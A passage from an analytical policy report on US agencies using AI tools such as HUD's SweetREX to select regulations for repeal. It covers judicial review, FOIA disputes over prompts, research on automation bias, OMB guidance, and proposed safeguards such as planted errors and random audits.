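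In other ways a repeal is easier to challenge than the termination of a grant. An agency can usually end a grant with a letter, but to repeal a rule it has to publish its reasons and, in most cases, answer comments. No contract is involved, so the challenger can argue directly under *State Farm*. If a preamble gave a reason as poor as the one about plastics, a court could easily reject it.

An earlier dispute in the case, over documents, applies most directly to repeals. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the NEH decision. None showed how DOGE had selected the grants or mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon held that the record had to include everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly, and that she couldn't apply the *State Farm* test without it. She ordered the government to add what was missing. It then produced about 3,700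 more documents, and the use of ChatGPT became known.

### Why a court may never see the prompt

Most challengers will have a harder time getting the prompt. The agency assembles the record, and courts presume that it is complete unless the challenger offers good evidence that something is missing. In the NEH case, more than a thousand people had received nearly identical letters, and the record contained no explanation of how they were chosen. A repeal, by contrast, comes with a preamble giving the agency's reasons, and a lawyer can write a good one without mentioning that a model marked the section first.

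In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that documents showing how officials debated a decision before making it are also not normally part of the record. An agency could argue that its prompts are such documents.

Courts also judge an agency by the reasons it gives, not by how its staff first thought of them. This makes some sense. If software flags a rule requiring sensors in heaters for a bad reason, but an engineer then establishes that every heater has a sensor and would have one without the rule, the repeal is sound and the software's prompt no longer matters much. Courts make an exception when the stated reason is a pretence, as the Supreme Court found in 2019 when the government tried to add a citizenship question to the census. But a challenger usually needs evidence of the pretence before a court will order the agency to hand over more records.

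The prompt matters much more when the repeal depends on what the model found. If an agency writes that it searched federal law and found nothing requiring a rule, the search is its evidence. A court can't judge whether the search was adequate without knowing which laws the tool received and what prompt it was given, just as it couldn't assess a survey without seeing the questions. In such a case, the record should include the prompt and the list of statutes.

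In August 2026 former federal officials warned that courts might overturn rules written with AI, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted by SEJ. The report also quotes a computer scientist on the problem that agencies have a duty to reason, but people generally can't tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Judges can't observe an official's thinking either, so an agency that checks the model's citations and gives its own reasons should be able to meet that duty. An agency that copies the model's explanation without checking it may have no reasoning to defend.

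### The lawsuits over records

Anyone can request agency documents under the Freedom of Information Act without challenging a repeal. Democracy Forward has used the act to ask how agencies use AI, and it has sued twice when they did not answer. One suit, against HUD and the State Department, seeks records that include HUD's use of AI to propose repeals. The timeline in Democracy Forward's *FOIA Lawsuit* lists no step after the complaint.

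The other case, *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, covers five requests that the group made to four agencies, including HUD and the GSA, between June and August 2025. In its answer, the government admitted that none of the agencies had decided on the requests by the time the group sued. It argued that some records might be exempt from disclosure and that the requests might be too burdensome or vague. The GSA had taken two months just to acknowledge a request about its use of AI in deregulation.

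HUD eventually released the slides and reviewer guide that describe SweetREX, but it withheld more than 100 documents about how DOGE staff had used AI to pick regulations. It claimed that a legal privilege covered AI prompts and "deliberative AI input". Lauren Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, writes that HUD had no apparent precedent or Justice Department guidance for this claim. Wired's *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won't Say How* says in its headline summary that the privilege "doesn't exist". For some records, HUD also cited a separate privilege for presidential communications.

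### Is a prompt part of an agency's deliberations?

HUD's claim is new but relies on an old exemption, which lets an agency withhold documents that record its internal discussions before a decision. The exemption is meant to let staff speak frankly and suggest ideas they later drop.

This fits some prompts quite well. Suppose a HUD employee tries three versions of a prompt, one of which asks whether the department could repeal all its rules on tribal housing. The employee may only be exploring the idea, as they might in a note to a colleague. If every such attempt could end up in a newspaper, staff would be more careful about what they typed and might test less. In 2021 the Supreme Court let two wildlife agencies withhold draft opinions on similar grounds, even though the drafts turned out to be the last opinions the agencies wrote on the proposal they were reviewing.

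The claim is weaker for the final prompt. Once HUD had run the same instructions over more than a thousand sections, they were more like a manual than an internal discussion. Courts have long held that an agency can't use this exemption to hide the standards it actually applies. Since 2016, an agency that withholds a document has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from releasing it. HUD has already published SweetREX's nine criteria and its instructions to staff, so it would need to explain what further harm releasing the prompt could do. Harper adds that the exemption is optional, so HUD could release the prompts even if the exemption applies.

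HUD's best reply would be that SweetREX only made recommendations. If staff made every decision, the prompt set no standard and was one step in their discussions. HUD could therefore cite human review, which it offers as a safeguard, to justify keeping the prompt secret. Catherine Sharkey warned in 2021 that agencies might do this.

A reasonable compromise would protect drafts and private exchanges but disclose the final prompt, the model's name and the list of legal texts it received. Outsiders could then repeat the review on the same sections and see whether a neutral prompt gives different answers.

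### Who can sue over a repeal

A challenger needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the repeal caused and that a court can remedy. In the NEH case, people who had lost grants could easily show standing. But in 2025 Judge McMahon dismissed the plaintiffs' broader complaints about closed programmes and lost staff, partly because the plaintiffs lacked standing to bring them.

The harm a repeal causes may never be challenged in court. Companies freed from a rule have no reason to complain, and the people it protected may never know that it helped them. If 50 million portable heaters are in use and a rule prevents 400 fires a year, repealing it raises the average heater's yearly risk of causing a fire by 1 in 125,000. A court might consider that injury too small and uncertain for any one household to sue.

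Businesses can have a stronger claim. State Farm, the insurance company in the 1983 case, stood to pay for injuries that airbags would have prevented. A home insurer might challenge the heater repeal for the same reason, and a manufacturer that had invested in sensors might sue because it now faced cheaper rivals. States often sue too, but they have to show an injury of their own.

Some repeals are not challenged in court. In April 2025 the Energy Department removed its definition of a showerhead, which limited how much water some models could use, and gave no reason except that the president had ordered it. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that nobody sued, perhaps because nearly all showerheads already met the old standard. They also found no challenge to a much more important repeal in December 2025, when the Justice Department removed its rules against discriminatory effects in federally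 funded programmes without taking comments before or after.

Even a successful lawsuit might soon achieve less. A court that finds a repeal unlawful can now usually cancel it for everyone, which restores the old rule. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges have that power, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If they don't, a court might have to limit its order to the people who sued. That could work for a company challenging a new rule, but it is hard to see how a court could restore the heater rule for one insurer without restoring it for every heater on sale.

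## Human review, audits and rules for the reviewers

A court can restore a wrongly deleted rule only if someone with standing sues, so agencies have to catch most of their mistakes themselves. DOGE, HUD and the Virginia governor's office all stressed that a person makes the final decision. How well this protects rules depends on how often people notice a tool's errors, which researchers have measured in other kinds of work.

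### How well people check a tool's answers

The experiment closest to agency work tested caseworkers on food stamp rules. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 45 multiple-choice questions to 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so they could set the share of correct ones between 53% and 100%.

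Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored 27 percentage points higher than the control group, and even those whose chatbot was right only 53% to 73% of the time scored 8 points higher. But on easy questions, where the control group did best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, so many caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own must have followed the chatbot.

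Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, although copying its answers would have given them 100%. If people reviewing regulations did the same, they would miss rules that should be deleted, whereas following bad advice would lead them to delete rules that should stay.

The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. A HUD reviewer could open the statute, but that only helps if the reviewer suspects a mistake.

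People may also correct a machine less readily when its mistake is harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which answers were right. The fair mark was either 8 or 2. When the mark shown was too low, teachers who believed an AI had given it ended up 22% further from the fair mark than teachers who believed a colleague had. Believing that an AI had given the mark made no significant difference when it was too generous.

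The 22% figure is a regression estimate, and the raw averages differ by only 14%, or a fifth of a mark. Reviewers might defer in the same way to a recommendation to delete a rule, since that is the harsh verdict, but nobody has tested this.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, to build trust. An agency could accidentally create the same problem if its staff began with sections on lottery games and closed programmes, where the tool is nearly always right, before moving to harder ones.

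Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that algorithmic risk scores have had at most a very small effect on judges' decisions, and that in one study the effect shrank over time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, found that child protection workers used an algorithm's predictions without following them mechanically, and that hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%.

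HUD's reviewers were experts in their own programmes, so they should have been harder to mislead about how a rule works in practice. But SweetREX's main finding was whether a statute requires a given section, which is a legal question. A programme officer who has run a housing scheme for 20 years may never have needed to know which law requires the department to keep a particular form.

### Fewer lawyers to check the law

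A lead lawyer had to approve every deletion at HUD. By 5 June 2025, when the review was spreading across the department, its Office of General Counsel had lost 39% of its staff. The figure comes from a Bloomberg report cited in the Revolving Door Project's *DOGE*, a critical account of the cost-cutting team. Half the managing attorneys in the Chicago, San Francisco and Seattle offices had left, along with all the managers in Denver.

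If the office's total work stayed the same, each remaining lawyer had 64% more to do. Regional lawyers may have handled few regulations, so losing them could matter less than losing other lawyers. Still, about 14 lawyers would have needed two full weeks to spend an hour on each of the 1,083 sections that DOGE reported.

Lawyers have a professional duty to check their work, but that doesn't guarantee they will. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a count of more than 1,700 legal cases involving facts, precedents or laws that an AI made up. The count doesn't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked it properly.

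AI can also help an overstretched lawyer. In Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, four professors report a randomised trial with about 100 law students. Those who used AI to combine several legal sources into one account of the law did 50% to 70% better than those who worked without it, and finished sooner. They also did better on a later task done without AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, noted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) that the trial compared AI with ordinary reading, not cursory review. An agency that would otherwise only skim the material might gain more.

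The results were worse when students used AI to revise a finished memo in 20 minutes. Weak drafts often improved, but some of the strongest declined. *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account of the trial published by Midwest Frontier AI, reports that the professors advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificially tight deadlines. A shrinking office with two weeks to complete a review works under similar conditions.

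Reviewers may also miss details they need if they read only the tool's explanation of a section. *Law or Flaw* (Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek, 2026) found a similar problem among criminal justice students, who answered questions using either an extract from a court decision or an AI summary of it. Students with the summary couldn't answer fully or correctly because it left out necessary details.

### The Administrative Conference's advice

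The most specific federal advice on these tools predates SweetREX. In June 2023 the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted a recommendation, printed in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2023), on using algorithms to review old rules. It covers tools that look for outdated or redundant rules, typing errors, wrong cross-references and overlaps, which is roughly what the tools at HHS and in Ohio did.

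The Conference left out tools that identify rules to "be modified, strengthened, or eliminated" to meet a statute's goals or reduce burdens, because it thought the risks and benefits of such uses were still unclear. Most of SweetREX's criteria fall into this category, so the advice does not cover the task that most needs it.

Much of the advice would still suit such a tool. Agencies should train the staff who use it, publish key information about how it works and consider setting up their own system to evaluate it. Decision makers should "carefully assess the output before relying on it". If the tool's analysis influences a new rulemaking, the agency should explain how. A repeal is legally a rulemaking, so an agency following this advice would disclose the tool's role in the preamble.

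The recommendation is not binding. It also doesn't define careful assessment, so an agency could claim to follow it even if its lawyers spent only a minute on each section.

### Does M-25-21 cover a repeal tool?

The White House Office of Management and Budget has issued general, binding instructions on federal AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. Its main safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to housing, or health and safety.

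An appendix lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, from medical diagnosis to decisions about public housing applications. The list doesn't include choosing which regulations to repeal, but it isn't exhaustive, so that use would still be high-impact if it met the definition.

Repealing the invented heater rule would plainly affect safety, and repealing a HUD rule on discrimination in mortgage assistance could affect civil rights and access to housing. It is harder to say whether the tool's output is a principal basis for the repeal. HUD could argue that it isn't, because staff, managers and lawyers all had to approve a deletion and the department would then write its own reasons. According to the memorandum, AI can be part of a process in a high-impact field without being a principal basis for the decision.

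This answer works for a tool that lists broken citations. It is weaker for SweetREX, which marked sections for deletion, gave the legal grounds, and let staff agree without writing anything. If nobody did further research, the output was the main basis for the choice, even if a staff member approved it. The Office of Management and Budget also says a use can be high-impact even with human oversight.

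Before using a high-impact tool, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the project reviews. The agency must also train the tool's operators and monitor the results. The test must reflect the outcomes the agency expects in real use, but the memorandum sets no maximum error rate.

Agencies can avoid these duties in several ways. They had until April 2026 to document their compliance, long after HUD's trial. An agency's chief AI officer can exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration by certifying it, and can also waive individual requirements. The public can't sue to enforce the memorandum, because it creates no rights for anyone outside government.

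### HUD's compliance plan

HUD's rules for classifying AI systems as high-impact may be broader than the memorandum's. Sidle (2025), in *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, describes a checklist about a system's effects on eligibility, access, benefits, rights and safety. HUD treats a system as high-impact if the answer to any item is yes. As Sidle describes it, the process has no separate check of whether the system's output is a principal basis for the decision. SweetREX would probably have counted as high-impact under that checklist, since it covered most of the department's regulations.

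Under the plan, HUD will not authorise a high-impact system for use until its safeguards pass review. The system's owner can ask to postpone testing, but only with a timetable for completing it and other protections in the meantime.

Sidle, HUD's chief AI officer, mentions neither SweetREX nor any review of regulations. The process starts when an office submits a request to the chief information officer, so it can't cover tools that arrive by another route. HUD didn't reconvene its AI governance board until July 2025, the same month DOGE reported that SweetREX had already processed more than a thousand sections of regulations.

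Public Citizen points out that a 2022 law requires agencies to publish an inventory of their current and planned uses of AI. SweetREX is missing from HUD's inventory, which shows the limits of relying on agencies to report their own use of AI.

An agency that tests a tool should compare reviewers who use it with reviewers who don't. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an AI system that helps Colorado officials draft questions about unemployment claims. Officials using it did no better and worked no faster than a control group handling the same cases without AI. Without that comparison, the tool would have looked like a success, because staff rated it highly and the results were much better than in the state's past cases.

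### Senator Husted's bill

A bill that Sen. Jon Husted introduced on 25 March 2025 would require an AI review of the whole federal code every year, with agency experts making the decisions, according to his office. It would also add a faster repeal procedure to the Administrative Procedure Act. Two other Republican senators, Joni Ernst and Marsha Blackburn, are co-sponsors.

The bill does not appear to have advanced since its introduction. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced.

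An annual check would stop obsolete text from piling up for decades, but it would also give reviewers more chances to delete a sound rule by mistake. If they wrongly delete 2% of sound rules each year, and each year's errors are independent, a sound rule has an 18% chance of being deleted within ten years. A faster repeal procedure would leave outsiders less time to object. Agencies could reduce wrongful deletions by recording why staff kept a section, so that the next year's reviewer doesn't have to work it out again.

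Husted's office says the annual review would help keep the code from growing and shrinking with the political climate. But if each administration can rewrite the AI's prompt, those swings could get larger.

### Equal explanations for keeping and deleting

The simplest control is to ask for the same amount of writing whichever way a reviewer decides. HUD's spreadsheet required a paragraph only from reviewers who objected to a marked deletion, which probably affected the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

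Supervision can add to the imbalance. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports a study of Avola, a tool that advises benefits caseworkers. One participant worried that busy caseworkers might avoid disagreeing with the tool because they might then have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. The researchers had not observed this. A manager could easily remove the risk by checking agreements as often as disagreements.

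Equal explanations catch errors that a reviewer notices but doesn't think are worth disputing. They won't help with errors that nobody notices, although a reviewer who has to write down why a rule is unnecessary may realise that they don't know. At ten minutes each, explanations for 1,083 sections would take about 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks for one person. An agency could cut this time considerably by letting staff write one explanation for all the sections of a closed programme.

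### Giving the model the rule's history

Preambles and legislative history catch mistakes about a rule's purpose, which the model would otherwise have to guess.

The extra text takes little effort to process, but finding it takes more. An agency may have amended a section six times and published a preamble with each amendment, and many older preambles exist only as scanned pages. Someone also has to check that the software has matched each preamble to the right paragraph.

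A preamble is the agency's argument for its rule, so it will bias the model towards keeping the rule. Its evidence may also be decades old, and a model that treats a 1990 fire count as current will keep rules it should have deleted.

### A second run to defend the rule

Asking a model to make the best case for keeping each marked section may reveal what the first run missed, such as another statute that requires the rule or a later section that depends on it.

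Research on document screening suggests why a second review is useful. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared two human methods of selecting relevant studies with two runs of GPT-5.4. Each found 82% to 83% of the 316 eligible studies. If two methods' misses were unrelated, both would miss only about 3% of the eligible studies. Two runs of one model probably miss many of the same studies, so a person paired with a model should do better. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that its authors found mistakes of their own because models flagged studies the humans had excluded.

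The second run should not decide the outcome. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* reports that the quality of the arguments swayed the AI judges' verdicts to a "striking" extent. A model told to defend every rule will also defend obsolete ones, such as a rule about telegraphs, so a lawyer still has to check its points. If it raised a checkable point on 200 of 1,000 marked sections, and each took half an hour to check, the lawyer would need 100 hours, which would cost far more than the computing.

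### Published prompts and review logs

Publishing the final prompt and the list of statutes lets outsiders find a slanted instruction or a missing statute, but it doesn't show whether staff checked the results.

A log would help show whether staff were checking the tool's work. It would record who reviewed each section, what the tool recommended, what the reviewer decided and how long the review took. A manager could then see if an office had approved 200 recommendations in an hour, or one every 18 seconds. If an office never disagreed with the tool, the manager would know to investigate whether the tool was excellent or staff were approving its recommendations without checking them.

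The software can keep such a log at almost no cost. Releasing it takes staff time, since someone has to remove names and legally protected material. Staff may also resent being timed, and some will leave a file open to look thorough. Publishing the prompt also makes it easier for a commenter to write a letter that manipulates the model.

### Planting rules with known answers

An agency can measure its reviewers' attention by including recommendations it knows are wrong. Lawyers would choose, say, 50 sections that a statute clearly requires and mark them for deletion with a plausible explanation. Researchers already test AI reviewers this way. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in scientific manuscripts, for example by changing a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place so that it contradicted the results elsewhere.

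The catch rate also helps estimate how many of the tool's own mistakes remain. Suppose staff catch 30 of the 50 planted mistakes, or 60%, and correctly reject 90 of the tool's own recommendations. If they catch real mistakes at the same rate, the tool made about 150 mistakes, and about 60 are still on the deletion list. This works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

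Preparing 50 sections at an hour each would take a lawyer just over a week, and reviewers would spend time on them too. The agency must remove every planted section from the list before it drafts the repeal, or the test will cause wrong deletions.

Staff should know that the list contains some deliberate mistakes. Telling them is fairer and may make them more alert. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned reported noticing errors in an AI's advice, compared with 82% of those who had not. DOGE did the opposite when it assured HUD's staff in its slides that the research was already complete.

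### Approval by the legislature

Legislators can catch a deletion that is legally sound but unpopular or unwise, as San Francisco's supervisors did when they restored several reports. They answer to voters and hear from people who don't read the Federal Register.

They are less likely to catch a wrong cross-reference on page 300 of a bill. The main drawback is the time required. If Congress spent one minute on each of 100,000 deletions, it would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks of 40 hours. It would therefore have to vote on large bundles, and members would know little about most of what was in them. Congressional approval makes more sense for a short list of contested repeals, while agencies handle the obsolete text.

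### Auditing a random sample

None of these controls measures how many wrong deletions got through. To find out, an agency has to pick deletions at random and have experienced lawyers examine each one from scratch, without seeing the tool's reasoning. Magesh and colleagues describe a similar practice in unemployment offices, where federal and state teams review a random sample of eligibility decisions every quarter.

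Suppose the auditors examine 300 deletions out of 100,000 and find no mistakes. The true error rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 1,000 wrong deletions. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of drawing 300 sound deletions in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the agency can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

Dividing three by the sample size gives a handy approximation. The table assumes the auditors find no errors and spend an hour on each deletion.

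| Deletions audited | Highest likely error rate | Wrong deletions in 100,000 | Auditors' time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | about 5% | up to 5,000 | 60 hours |
| 300 | about 1% | up to 1,000 | 300 hours |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | up to 300 | 1,000 hours |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | up to 100 | 3,000 hours |

Even the largest of these audits would take one person about a year and a half, which is modest for a plan to delete half of all federal regulations. If the auditors found six errors in 300 deletions, the best estimate of the error rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%. In 100,000 deletions, that would mean between 700 and 4,300 errors, and the agency should stop and find out what the six had in common.

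A single sample for the whole government can miss a problem in one agency. Suppose one agency made 400 errors in its 2,000 deletions and every other agency made none. A random sample of 300 deletions from across the government would have a 30% chance of including none of those errors. Auditing each agency separately would solve this, but would take 300 hours per agency. Health and safety rules should also have their own sample, because one wrong deletion among them can do more harm than a hundred elsewhere. If there were only 2,000 of these rules, one lawyer could read them all in a year.

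Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise only 60% of the wrong deletions they examine, finding none in a sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of about 1.7%, or 1,700 wrong deletions. Two auditors working separately on each section would catch more but double the cost.

The agency should also audit 300 sections that the tool recommended keeping. This would take another 300 hours and would show how much obsolete text the review had missed.
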